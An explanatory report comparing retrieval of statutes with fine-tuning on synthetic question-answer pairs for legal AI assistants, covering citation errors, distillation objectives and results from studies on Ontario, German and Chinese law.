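# Retrieved statutes or fine-tuning on synthetic question-answer pairs: how reliably each ties legal answers to the law

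## Two ways to give a legal assistant the law

A legal assistant built on a language model answers questions about the law in ordinary prose. The model is a neural network that produces text one fragment (a token) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets its weights, the numbers that determine which token comes next. What the model can state from its weights alone, with no text supplied, is its parametric memory. This memory can contain almost nothing about a minor statute. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 27 tenancy questions that required it to cite Ontario law. The model scored zero, and 81% of its citations were to provisions that do not exist.

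Developers can give a legal assistant the law in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of statutes for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on examples, which changes its weights. This report considers fine-tuning on synthetic question-answer pairs, which another language model writes from the text of statutory articles. Developers hope the trained model will then answer as if the relevant article were in its prompt.

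A legal answer must rest on the governing provision (the article or section that decides the question), in the version in force on the date of the facts. It must also state the provision's wording accurately, include any exceptions, and cite the provision precisely enough for a reader to check.

Asaria and colleagues use the example question "How much notice must a landlord give to enter my unit?" Under section 27(1) of Ontario's *Residential Tenancies Act, 2006*, a landlord entering for repairs or another listed purpose must give written notice at least 24 hours ahead. Section 27(3) requires the notice to specify the reason, the day and a time between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Section 26 allows entry without written notice in emergencies, with consent at the door, for some cleaning, and for showings to prospective tenants once the tenancy is due to end. Under section 5, the Act does not apply to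 some people, including anyone who must share a kitchen or bathroom with an owner living in the building. The date of the visit can also matter, because since 1 July 2026 a new section 36.1(4) has expressly counted a reasonable inspection of a tenant's own air conditioner among the grounds for entry under section 27(1).

This is about as simple as a legal question gets, and it is still easy to get wrong. In describing their task, Asaria and colleagues give section 26(1) as the sample citation for this question, but that is the rule on entry without notice.

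### Looking the provision up

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system cuts the statute into chunks, which are what its search returns. Where the cuts fall matters a good deal in law. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared 21 strategies for cutting up and indexing the German Civil Code (BGB). Fixed-length windows broke § 535, on the duties of landlord and tenant, in the middle of a sentence. Worse, a method that let a language model choose the boundaries split § 112 between the rule that a minor with permission to run a business has full capacity for its transactions and the exception for transactions that need a family court's approval. Even cutting at every subsection, as the statute itself does, separates the liability in § 122(1) from its exclusion in § 122(2). Searching small chunks but giving the model the whole section each one came from partly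 solves this problem. For Ontario, Asaria and colleagues made every section a single chunk, 358 in all, including those in the main regulation under the Act.

The program then builds an index. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of search in their survey of RAG, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*. Sparse search, typically with a formula called BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the chunk's length. Dense search uses a neural network to turn each chunk and the question into lists of numbers, called embeddings. A chunk's score is the dot product of its list and the question's, which tends to be high when their meanings are close. On the landlord question, the word "notice" adds little to a BM25 search because it appears throughout a tenancy act, mostly in connection with ending the tenancy.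 "Enter" narrows the search more, though it also matches every clause about entering into an agreement. Dense search could match "come into my flat" to a section headed "Entry with notice", but it is less reliable with exact terms and section numbers. Many systems, including the Ontario one, combine the two.

When the question arrives, the program ranks the chunks and keeps the best *k*. The usual measure is recall at *k*, the share of the relevant provisions that are among those *k*. For the Ontario questions, recall was 0.815 with five chunks and 0.889 with ten. On the German code, Prior and colleagues got no higher than 0.47 with ten sections. Their 525 questions described everyday problems in lay terms, with about 1.7 relevant sections each, and the code has nearly seven times as many sections as the Ontario collection, which probably explains much of the gap. None of their strategies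 followed cross-references between sections.

Last, the program pastes the retrieved chunks and the question into one prompt, with an instruction such as to cite only from the text supplied, and the model writes its answer. Sunil and colleagues put the process in a formula. If *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *d* a retrieved passage, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) · P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The answer depends on how likely the search is to return each passage, and on what the model does with it.

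Suppose the search for the landlord question returns sections 25, 26, 27 and 44. The prompt then contains the 24-hour rule and its exceptions, and the model can copy the citation "27(1)" from it. The prompt also contains a distractor, section 44, which sets 60 days' notice for ending a monthly tenancy. If section 27 had ranked sixth in a search that kept five results, the closest text in the prompt would be section 26, and the model could fluently but wrongly tell the tenant that landlords need no written notice. Neither search is likely to return section 5, because the tenant did not mention the kitchen.

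### Training on question-answer pairs

Fine-tuning turns the same statute into training examples. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, gave a language model one section of a German code at a time and had it write questions with answers. Each answer had to rely only on that text and cite the law and section. For § 857 BGB, under which possession passes to the heir, the model wrote a plain question about what happens to a dead person's possession. It also wrote one from a sole heir who wonders whether to wait for court proceedings before touching a brother's belongings. The second question contains no section number, so the trained model has to learn to supply it. A reviewer model given the same statute text then removed pairs that were unanswerable, unsupported or redundant.

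Asaria and colleagues made 2,148 synthetic question-answer pairs for Ontario law and trained on 1,473 of them. An example for section 27 might match the question "My landlord wants to come in and fix the sink. How much warning do I get?" with the answer "Your landlord must give you at least 24 hours' written notice under section 27(1)."

Training shows the model the question and measures how much probability it gives to each token of the reference answer in turn. The loss is

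L = − Σ log P(token *t* of the answer | question, earlier tokens of the answer),

and the training program nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. With invented numbers: if the model gives "27" a probability of 0.2 after the word "section", that token adds 1.61 to the loss, and if training lifts the probability to 0.8, it adds 0.22. Two things follow for law. The section number is one or two tokens among perhaps thirty, and the standard loss gives it no extra weight, although a wrong number spoils the citation. And the loss compares the output with the written answer, never with the statute, so a mistake in a pair becomes something to learn.

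Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most of this work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses W + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scaling factor. The dimension that B and A share, called the rank, determines how many entries are trained. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while at rank 16 the two thin matrices together have 131,072, under 1% of that. Bashir and colleagues used rank 16 and went through the training data seven times, which took 9 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor.

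After fine-tuning, the model receives the landlord question alone, with no search and no statute in the prompt. If it produces "24 hours" and "section 27(1)", it generates them the same way as the rest of the sentence. In the Ontario experiment, it mostly failed to give the right citation. Fine-tuning cut the share of non-existent citations from 81% to 14.8%, but the citation score rose only from zero to 0.148. The model seems to have learned what an Ontario citation looks like far better than which one to give.

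Training and answering of this kind are closed-book, which means the prompt leaves out the statute that an open-book prompt would include. Developers can also fine-tune a model open-book, on examples that include the law. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), on legal questions in Bangladesh, each training example has the same form as a RAG prompt, with a block of retrieved sections beside the question. A model trained this way mostly learns how to use a text, and this does not carry over to working without one. *GRACE* (2026), on Canadian law, reports that when researchers withheld the act from a model fine-tuned with it in the prompt, the model's unsupported citations rose from 19.5% to 83.2%.

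### How answers go wrong, and what a reader can notice

A fabricated citation refers to a law or section that does not exist, such as section 27(9) of the Ontario Act, where section 27 ends at subsection (3). A misgrounded answer cites a real provision that does not support its claim, such as "24 hours, under section 26(1)". A stale answer applies wording that was not in force on the relevant date, such as section 36.1(4) for an inspection in May 2026. An incomplete answer gives the rule but omits a condition or exception that changes the result, such as "24 hours" with no mention of emergencies. An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because the governing text is missing, and fails to abstain when it answers anyway. If the tenant does share a kitchen with a resident owner, an assistant that has only this Act should reply that the Act does not apply and that it cannot give the notice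 period.

The term "misgrounded" comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools that uses grounding in a stricter sense than computer scientists do. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it is faithful to the documents supplied. In the legal sense, it must rest on the law that governs the question. If a model receives only section 26 and accurately reports that written notice is unnecessary, its answer is grounded in the computer science sense but not in the legal one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) treats the use of another jurisdiction's law as a separate category of error, but here it counts as misgrounding.

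The two designs differ in how much of this a reader can catch without doing the research again.

| Failure | RAG, with the retrieved text shown | Closed-book fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A program can reject any citation missing from the collection | The same check works, but someone has to add a list of real provisions |
| Misgrounded answer | The reader can compare the answer with the passage beside it | The reader has to find the provision first |
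| Stale answer | Visible if the passage carries its date | No outward sign |
| Incomplete answer | Visible only if the retrieved text includes the exception | Visible only to someone who opens the statute |
| Failure to abstain | The reader may notice that no passage bears on the question | No outward sign |

Fabrication is the easiest error to deal with. The Ontario RAG system had no fabricated citations, but Asaria and colleagues note that this was true by construction, because the model could cite only from retrieved text and the scorer checked citations against the same inventory of provisions. The system still made other errors. When the search missed the governing section, the model cited a neighbouring one on a similar topic, which passes the check because it exists. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* similarly finds that existence checks in general miss a lot, although what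 they flag is usually a real fabrication.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted five kinds of error in excerpts from American appellate briefs and had AI agents with search tools look for them. All but the weakest model caught more than 80% of the non-existent cases. GPT-5, which caught the most errors overall, found 83.2% of the misstated holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, and more than half of its flags were false alarms. Page numbers for court decisions are often in paid databases. Statutes are usually free to read and have their own numbering, so a wrong subsection should be easier to catch than a wrong page number.

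The main argument in principle against storing law in a model's weights is that laws change. *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls legal knowledge in weights "stale on arrival" for this reason. This is an argument, not a test of how stale such answers get, and it comes from a team that gave up its attempt to fine-tune the answering model. A retrieval index also goes out of date if nobody refreshes it, though replacing a chunk is a much smaller job than retraining.

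### When search beats memory

A simple model helps to compare the two. Let *r* be the probability that search finds the governing provision, c₁ the probability of a right answer when the model has that text, and c₀ the probability when it lacks it. This is the sum from the RAG survey reduced to two cases:

RAG is right with probability r·c₁ + (1 − r)·c₀.

If a closed-book fine-tuned model is right with probability *m*, RAG overtakes it once

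r > (m − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀).

With the invented values c₁ = 0.85, c₀ = 0.30 and m = 0.55, the threshold is 0.25 / 0.55, or about 0.45. At the Ontario search's recall of 0.815, RAG would be right about 75% of the time, well above the fine-tuned model's 55%. At the German search's recall of 0.47, it would be right about 56% of the time, almost the same as the fine-tuned model. If *m* exceeds c₁, even a perfect search would leave RAG behind, because the fine-tuned model is more accurate from memory than the RAG model is with the right text in its prompt.

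The Ontario experiment gives a rough estimate of the threshold. RAG scored 0.44 with five chunks. If a missed search earns nothing, dividing that score by the search's recall of 0.815 puts c₁ at about 0.54, and with *m* at 0.148 the threshold is about 0.27. The search could therefore have lost two thirds of its recall before answering from memory did as well. These figures are uncertain because there were only 27 questions, each worth nearly four percentage points, and the right section with the wrong subsection earned half credit, but recall was far above the threshold. Fine-tuning and retrieval together scored 0.481 with ten chunks, one question better than RAG alone, and 0.333 with five, which was worse. The paper treats differences of that size as noise.

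c₀ and c₁ can change with the passages retrieved, although the formula treats them as fixed. Irrelevant passages can make a model's answers worse than having no passages at all. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, found that one form of search lowered the essay scores of two Mistral models by 2.47 and 1.85 points compared with no retrieval. Longer lists of passages can also lower c₁. When Asaria and colleagues went from five chunks to ten, recall rose but the score of RAG alone fell from 0.44 to 0.37, though that difference is again only a couple of questions. The formula also counts a provision as found even when its exception is in another chunk that was not retrieved.

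It also leaves out abstention and the harm done by errors, which could matter more than the threshold. With the same invented values and *r* at 0.45, a RAG system that declines to answer whenever its search fails is right on 38% of questions, wrong on 7% and gives no answer on 55%. The fine-tuned model is right on 55% and wrong on 45%. If a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good, the RAG system is better, even though it declines most questions. This assumes that the system can detect a failed search. The Ontario system could not, and cited an adjacent section.

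## Training a model to answer as if the article were in front of it

A closed-book model could replace search entirely only if training raised *m*, its accuracy from memory, to c₁, the accuracy of a model with the right text in its prompt. The Ontario model fell far short of that, but one training method is designed to reach it.

### The distillation objective

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Here the teacher has a document *D* in its prompt, such as section 27 of the Ontario Act, and the student has only the question *q*. Training minimises

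KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(a | D, q) · log [ p_T(a | D, q) / p_S(a | q) ],

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when student and teacher give every answer the same probability. It is large when the student gives very little probability to an answer that the teacher favours.

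Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used one network as both teacher and student. A language model wrote questions about a document and then answered them. For each question-answer pair, the network ran once as the teacher, with the document in the prompt, and once as the student, without the document but with LoRA matrices added to its weights. Training adjusted these matrices to bring the student's probabilities for every possible next token, at each point in the answer, closer to the teacher's. Because both start from the same weights, the student has little to learn except what the document contributes.

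Most legal projects do something simpler. They have the teacher write an answer, and they fine-tune the student on it with the ordinary loss. On average this minimises the same quantity. If the answers are samples from the teacher, the expected loss is

−Σ p_T(a | D, q) · log p_S(a | q) = H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_S).

Adding and subtracting Σ p_T · log p_T on the left gives the right-hand side. The entropy, H(p_T), measures how much the teacher's answers vary and does not depend on the student. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the same conclusion for fine-tuning on any fixed teacher's output. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that comparing whole answers is equivalent to summing the comparisons token by token, provided that the teacher writes the answers. So fine-tuning on pairs that a model wrote from an article is a sampled form of distillation.

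As an invented example, suppose that the teacher, with several sections of the Act in its prompt, cites section "27" nine times in ten and "26" otherwise, while the untrained student writes "27" with probability 0.2 and "26" with probability 0.8. The expected loss is 1.471, of which 0.325 is entropy and 1.146 is divergence. Training can remove only the divergence, so a student that matches the teacher perfectly still cites section 26 one time in ten.

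Real projects depart from the formula. They usually take one answer per question, and often make the sampling favour likely answers. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), an early version of the method for machine translation, used a search for high-probability outputs instead of random samples. This would tend to remove the stray "26", but also any sign of the teacher's uncertainty. A filter that deletes unsupported pairs, like the one in the German pipeline, changes the target too, probably for the better, since the student imitates only the answers that passed. A single sampled answer also presents "27" or "26" as certain, whereas full distillation trains the student on both probabilities at once. This last difference would disappear only with unlimited samples.

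### What the imitation leaves out

The loss compares the student's answers with those the teacher gave with the article in its prompt. The student answers without the article, so if training has only partly succeeded, it has no text in its prompt to correct the error.

Some training data hides whether the law was retrieved or recalled. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, built a family of Chinese legal models using a teacher model that worked with retrieved statutes. A strong language model then rewrote the teacher's reasoning to remove phrases such as "according to the reference materials", so that the law appeared to come from the model's own knowledge. They did this because users rarely supply reference materials, and they expect it to reduce hallucinated citations. But the student also learns to write about law it recalls in the same way as the teacher wrote about law in its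 prompt, so a reader cannot tell the two apart.

Training is also limited by coverage. It minimises an average over the generated questions, so it constrains the student on other questions only through whatever generalisation occurs. The choice of *D* matters as much. If the teacher's prompt contains only section 27, its answer will probably omit the emergencies in section 26 and the shared kitchens in section 5, and a student that matches the teacher perfectly will omit them too. Writing pairs one article at a time therefore carries the problem of badly chosen chunks into the weights, where a better search can no longer fix it.

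The student also learns the law as it stood at the document's date, so its answers can become outdated when the law changes. Even after retraining on new pairs, what it learned from the old ones may still bias its answers toward the old law.

Lastly, the student gets no practice at noticing that a provision is missing. In training, the teacher always has a text that answers the question, and pipelines often delete the pairs where it does not. One method that Kujanpää and colleagues tested for comparison withholds the right passage in 40% of training examples and leaves irrelevant passages in the prompt, but it does this to teach the model to answer anyway. That may be useful in a quiz, but a legal assistant without the right passage should usually abstain. Developers could add examples in which the teacher declines, though the student would still have no failed search to prompt it to decline.

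### How close the student gets

Kujanpää and colleagues tested distillation on Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles and Reddit posts. They used about 200 passages from each source and 1,000 test questions, and generated 30 training questions per test question from the passages alone. A language model graded the answers as right or wrong, and a manual check suggested that about 2% of its grades were clearly mistaken. The percentages of correct answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were as follows.

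| Method | Amazon | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sampled answers | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Distillation with wider coverage of facts | 89.4 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 80.3 |
| RAG without training | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Distillation and RAG | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 77.8 |

Distillation provides the best evidence that imitation can work. It came within a point of RAG on average and did slightly better with wider coverage. Ordinary fine-tuning scored about eight points below distillation, although in theory both minimise the same quantity. Fine-tuning needed roughly ten times as much data to match distillation with 20 training questions per test question, and it never reached distillation's best scores.

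Training was likely easier in this experiment than it would be on a statute. The team generated about 150 training questions per passage, while the Ontario project trained on about four pairs per section, a large gap even though its sections are probably shorter. Each test question also came from a single passage. Legal questions with an exception in another section look more like those in HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages. Distillation still improved closed-book answers substantially on HotpotQA, but Kujanpää and colleagues describe RAG as a strong baseline there.

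The 8B and 14B students did no better when a stronger model wrote their training answers. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers for Llama-3-8B, the score for ordinary fine-tuning on the Reddit posts fell from 69.8% to 60.5%. Kujanpää and colleagues attribute such losses to differences in style, which the student learns along with the facts. Only the smallest student, with 3 billion parameters, did better when a larger model wrote its answers. This is a problem for legal projects because it is common practice to have the best available model write the question-answer pairs.

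Training also damaged other abilities. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.3% before training, 34.0% after distillation and 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its law score fell from 26.5% to 23.4% after distillation and 22.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Filling half of each training batch with general instructions, on which the student had to keep its original behaviour, raised the average after distillation to 37.2%. The distilled model could still use retrieved passages, as the last row of the table shows. In experiments on Italian energy regulation, however, training weakened a model's attention to supplied text.

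### Training on the student's own answers

In the setups so far, the student learns from answers written in advance. In on-policy distillation, an increasingly popular alternative, the student writes an answer without the document, and the teacher, which has the document, supplies its own probabilities at each token. This lets the student practise on the kinds of sentence it will produce. However, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) found in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* that this method works worse than learning from answers written in advance for putting documents into a model's weights.

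They identified two causes. On-policy distillation normally minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The resulting push on a token *a* is proportional to

p_S(a) · [ log( p_S(a) / p_T(a) ) − KL(p_S ‖ p_T) ],

and this shrinks to nothing as p_S(a) approaches zero. Suppose there are only two options, and the student gives "27" a probability of 0.001 where the teacher gives it 0.95. The push towards "27" has a size of about 0.01, against 0.95 under the usual direction. Tokens that the student considers very unlikely are precisely the ones it needs the document for.

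The other cause is that the student trains on answers it writes itself. If it writes "section 26" when the correct citation is "section 27(1)", the rest of the answer teaches it how to continue from "section 26". It gets no practice at adding "(1)" after "section 27" until it has learned to write "27". A prewritten answer contains the full citation, so it trains both steps at once.

To separate these effects, Cho and colleagues gave the teacher a list of 64 names with random codes, which no model could know or guess, and varied the length of the codes and the number of possible characters. In the easiest case shown, training in the usual direction reached its maximum within 100 steps, while the reversed version was still improving at step 400. Even in the usual direction, training on the student's own outputs broke down once codes were longer than a few dozen tokens, while training on prewritten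 codes stayed near the maximum. A section number is short, but the exact wording of a provision can easily reach a hundred tokens. Statutory prose is far more predictable than a random code, so the length at which problems start may be quite different.

They then trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on 20 real papers on language processing and 20 real biomedical articles. Each document had its own training run, with 600 to 1,300 question-answer pairs. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answer (F1) for the language papers and how high the right answer ranked (mean reciprocal rank) for the biomedical articles.

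| Method | Llama-3.1, language papers | Llama-3.1, biomedical | Qwen3, language papers | Qwen3, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no document | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.276 |
| Distillation on prewritten answers | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Adaptive-policy distillation | 0.558 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.426 |
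| No training, document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

The team's own method, adaptive-policy distillation, measures how much teacher and student disagree at each token. Where they disagree strongly, it shifts both the choice of the next token and the direction of the loss towards the teacher. A version in which the teacher contributed only 2–3% of the sampling raised the Llama biomedical score from 0.324 to 0.444. Most of what a document adds to an answer seems to be in a few tokens. In a legal answer, these would presumably include the section number, the time limit and the word "unless".

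For legal projects this is mildly reassuring, because the comparison favors fine-tuning on prewritten pairs. The bottom row is less reassuring. Even with just one document to learn, the best method closed only about half to two thirds of the gap between an untrained model and the same model with the document in its prompt. That is much worse than the near-parity Kujanpää and colleagues found. The tests were probably harder, since they used technical papers instead of reviews and news stories and scored answers more strictly than a judge marking them right or wrong. Too few pairs can hardly be the reason. A statute seems closer to the technical papers. The two studies' results also differ for ordinary fine-tuning, which beat plain distillation on Llama here and lost to it on Qwen, so full distillation may not always be worth the extra trouble.

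### Facts that come out only under some questions

A low closed-book score could mean that the model never learned the provision, or that it did but the question didn't elicit it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these possibilities using invented countries and capitals.

They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other saw the same facts as statements and in four other forms, including questions and commands. In the second, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any later difference in how well they recalled the new facts had to come from the first stage.

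The two copies gave the right new capital 99.5% and 99.7% of the time when prompted to complete a statement. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a format neither was trained on, the statement-only copy scored 0.0% and the other 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long left it at zero, but it had still learned the new capitals. When Jang and colleagues took the network's internal state just before the answer from a successful prompt and put it into the failing one, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%.

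The earlier practice helped even when it covered a different subject or false facts. Practice with currencies raised the average for capitals over two untrained forms from 1.2% to 94.4%, and practice with wrong capitals raised it to 68.1%. But even the better copy, after experience of many forms, managed only 22.7% with "X capital:".

These were small models, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the facts were one word long. A modern assistant has already been trained on a huge variety of questions, so it is less likely to fail completely in this way. Still, the experiment gives a reason to write several kinds of question about each article, and to be wary of tests whose questions resemble the training pairs. It also casts doubt on training a model to recite. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built recitation pairs from 3,165 provisions.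 One asks for the content of Article 16 of the law on mediation and arbitration of labour disputes. The answer is the official text, under which a worker can ask a court for a payment order if the employer breaks a mediation agreement about unpaid wages. A worker with that problem will describe the employer and the wages to find out which article applies, whereas the training question already gives the article number.

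### New facts and hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) raised an earlier worry about this approach in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned them. The researchers concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from their original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it.

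Later work has confirmed the effect and narrowed down its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on facts kept out of the training set peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out of training, accuracy stayed level, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from earlier research: after a model learns a new fact, the words of its answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. In a statute with hundreds of similar-looking section numbers, that would produce misgrounded answers.

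*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the original effect and then studies one remedy, matching the training data to what the model already knows. This seems sensible for general assistants, but it would remove most of the material from a project meant to teach a minor statute. A team with that goal has to train on new facts, though it can limit the damage by mixing in other data, as Kujanpää and colleagues did.

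### Reciting Chinese statutes

National statutes are public and widely copied, so large models may have learned much of their text without legal training. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much, using all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 dated versions, split into 64,849 entries. In one task, the model received the text of a provision and had to give its number. In the other, it received the number and the date of the version and had to recite the text. None of the ten models, all from early 2025 or before, had special legal training.

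The best of them, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, gave the right article number 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 55.8%, but the fourth-placed model reached only 24.1%. The models did much worse on paragraphs and subparagraphs, which courts often need to cite. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy at paragraph level was about a third of accuracy at article level. Doubao's recitations were also the most accurate, but about one character in eleven was wrong.

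DeepSeek-R1's errors show why near-misses matter in law, because they all read like statute. When asked for Article 45 of the Advertising Law, which requires venues and platforms to stop illegal advertisements, it gave the correct text but then continued with the fines from Article 64. In a provision of the Patent Law on confidentiality reviews, it replaced "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures". For one article of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, it produced a rule about travellers stranded by equipment failure, which Xu and colleagues could not find in any version of that law. It also gave superseded wording for a provision of the Civil Procedure Law, although the prompt gave the date.

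Web search can still return outdated law. When DeepSeek-R1 searched the web for Article 82 of the Securities Law as it stood in August 2014, it returned the 1998 wording, which had moved to Article 89 in 2005. The source page's 1998 date appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model used the page anyway. A reader who checked the source could also have seen the date. A collection of dated versions of the law would have prevented the mistake with less effort than training the model.

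Models that recall the law better also tend to do better legal work. Across the ten models, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between paragraph-level accuracy and the quality of case analysis. *GPBam* found a stronger relationship in Germany, where 32 models had to recite provisions from their identifiers alone. Recall of the provisions most relevant to its public law exams had a rank correlation of 0.92 with essay scores. This does not show that memorising statutes improves essays, since a more capable model is likely to be better at both. Giving seven of the models nearly all the provisions cited in the reference solutions added only 2 to 6 points out of 100. The text of the law is therefore only a small part of what makes the best models better, and recitation training alone would probably not supply the rest.

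Li and colleagues explicitly trained models to memorise the law. They started from Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained them further on about 100 billion tokens, roughly 60% of them legal, and then on 500,000 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model was given the name of a statute or an article number and had to produce the original text. The reward was ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the official wording. Later stages rewarded finding the provisions that apply to a set of facts, analysing cases, predicting judgments and drafting documents.

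ROUGE does little to prevent the errors that matter most. If a provision has 30 words and the model changes "24 hours" to "48 hours", 29 of the 30 words still match, and the model gets about 97% of the reward. In the stage on applying statutes, a provision counted as correct if its ROUGE score exceeded 0.5.

Li and colleagues report no separate score for verbatim recitation. The nearest evidence comes from *LexEval* (2024), a Chinese legal benchmark with 1,000 questions that legal experts built from the Criminal Law and the Civil Code. On these, LegalOne-8B scored 99.7%, against 87.8% for the standard Qwen3-8B, and the 1.7-billion version scored 96.0%, against 49.1%. So a small model can learn two major codes well enough to answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions about them. But the LegalOne models were trained on far more data than a few thousand synthetic pairs, and the published comparisons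 do not isolate the effect of the recitation stage, so the 100 billion tokens may account for most of the gain. Qwen3-Max, a much larger general model, reached 99.3% without the legal training.

Another *LexEval* task has 300 questions based on records of how Chinese legal provisions changed over time. LegalOne-8B scored 28.3% on this task, up from 20.7% for Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5, the best model in the comparison, scored 31.3%. The questions range over Chinese legal history, so they do not directly test whether a model can find the version in force. The training data would have helped little with that either, because Li and colleagues kept legal documents from the past five years and gave priority to provisions currently in force. That is a reasonable choice for a model that can hold only one version of the law, but it leaves the model poorly prepared for a dispute whose facts predate the latest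 amendment.

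## Question-answer pairs written from the German codes

LegalOne needed about 100 billion tokens of extra training. Bashir and colleagues, mostly from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tried to improve small open models on German law with 23,905 synthetic question-answer pairs and about ten hours of computing. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) marked each answer to open questions about the German Civil Code right or wrong. Google's open model Gemma 3 12B improved from 36.8% to 76.4%, slightly above GPT-5's score.

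Every test question on the code came from a section that the training pairs left out, so the test measures only what carries over to unseen sections. The improvement therefore did not come from the model remembering the articles it had trained on, and the result is weaker evidence than it looks that such pairs can put a statute into a model's weights.

### Writing and filtering the pairs

GPT-4 wrote two separate training sets of question-answer pairs from the sections of the Civil Code (BGB), the Criminal Code, the Social Code and the Basic Law, Germany's constitution.

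For the simpler set, Bashir and colleagues used one prompt to give GPT-4 a passage and ask for questions that arise naturally from it. From § 857 BGB, under which possession passes to the heir, GPT-4 wrote a question asking which provision of which law governs the inheritability of possession. Only someone already reading the code would ask this, and the answer names § 857 without stating the rule. The researchers trained on all 15,734 pairs in this set without filtering them.

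For the other set, they wrote four prompts of increasing difficulty. Level 1 asks what a section provides and when it applies, with up to five pairs per section. The plain question about a dead person's possession is at this level, and a model learns the rule together with its number from the pair. Level 2 also allows up to five pairs, but the question cannot include the law's name or section number. The sole heir's question about a brother's belongings is an example. That pair links a layperson's words to § 857, which a real client cannot do alone.

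At level 3, GPT-4 was told to write up to three short scenarios that avoid the statute's wording. In the § 857 scenario, a tenant has died, the flat is locked and the heir is days away. An acquaintance removes valuables and argues that the heir does not yet possess them because the heir has never physically taken them. The answer applies § 857 and rejects the argument, so the model is trained on a conclusion about facts as well as a rule. At level 4, GPT-4 received two or more sections and was told to write a scenario that needs at least two of them. It could return nothing if the sections did not fit together.

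Answers in both sets had to use only the supplied text and cite their section, and the prompt for the simpler set even included an instruction to cite subsections. This rule therefore cannot explain why the two sets performed so differently.

GPT-4 then reviewed the graded pairs, usually five at a time, against the statute text. It could delete a pair but not rewrite it.

| Type of question | Written | Kept | Rejected |
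|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: what the section provides | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| Level 2: client's question, no section number | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| Level 3: short scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| Level 4: several sections | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| All | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

The scenarios have the highest rejection rate, perhaps because a single section rarely settles a realistic dispute on its own. Bashir and colleagues describe the rejections as concentrated in Levels 1 and 2, where paraphrases repeat each other most. Those levels account for two thirds of the rejected pairs, but also for most of the candidates.

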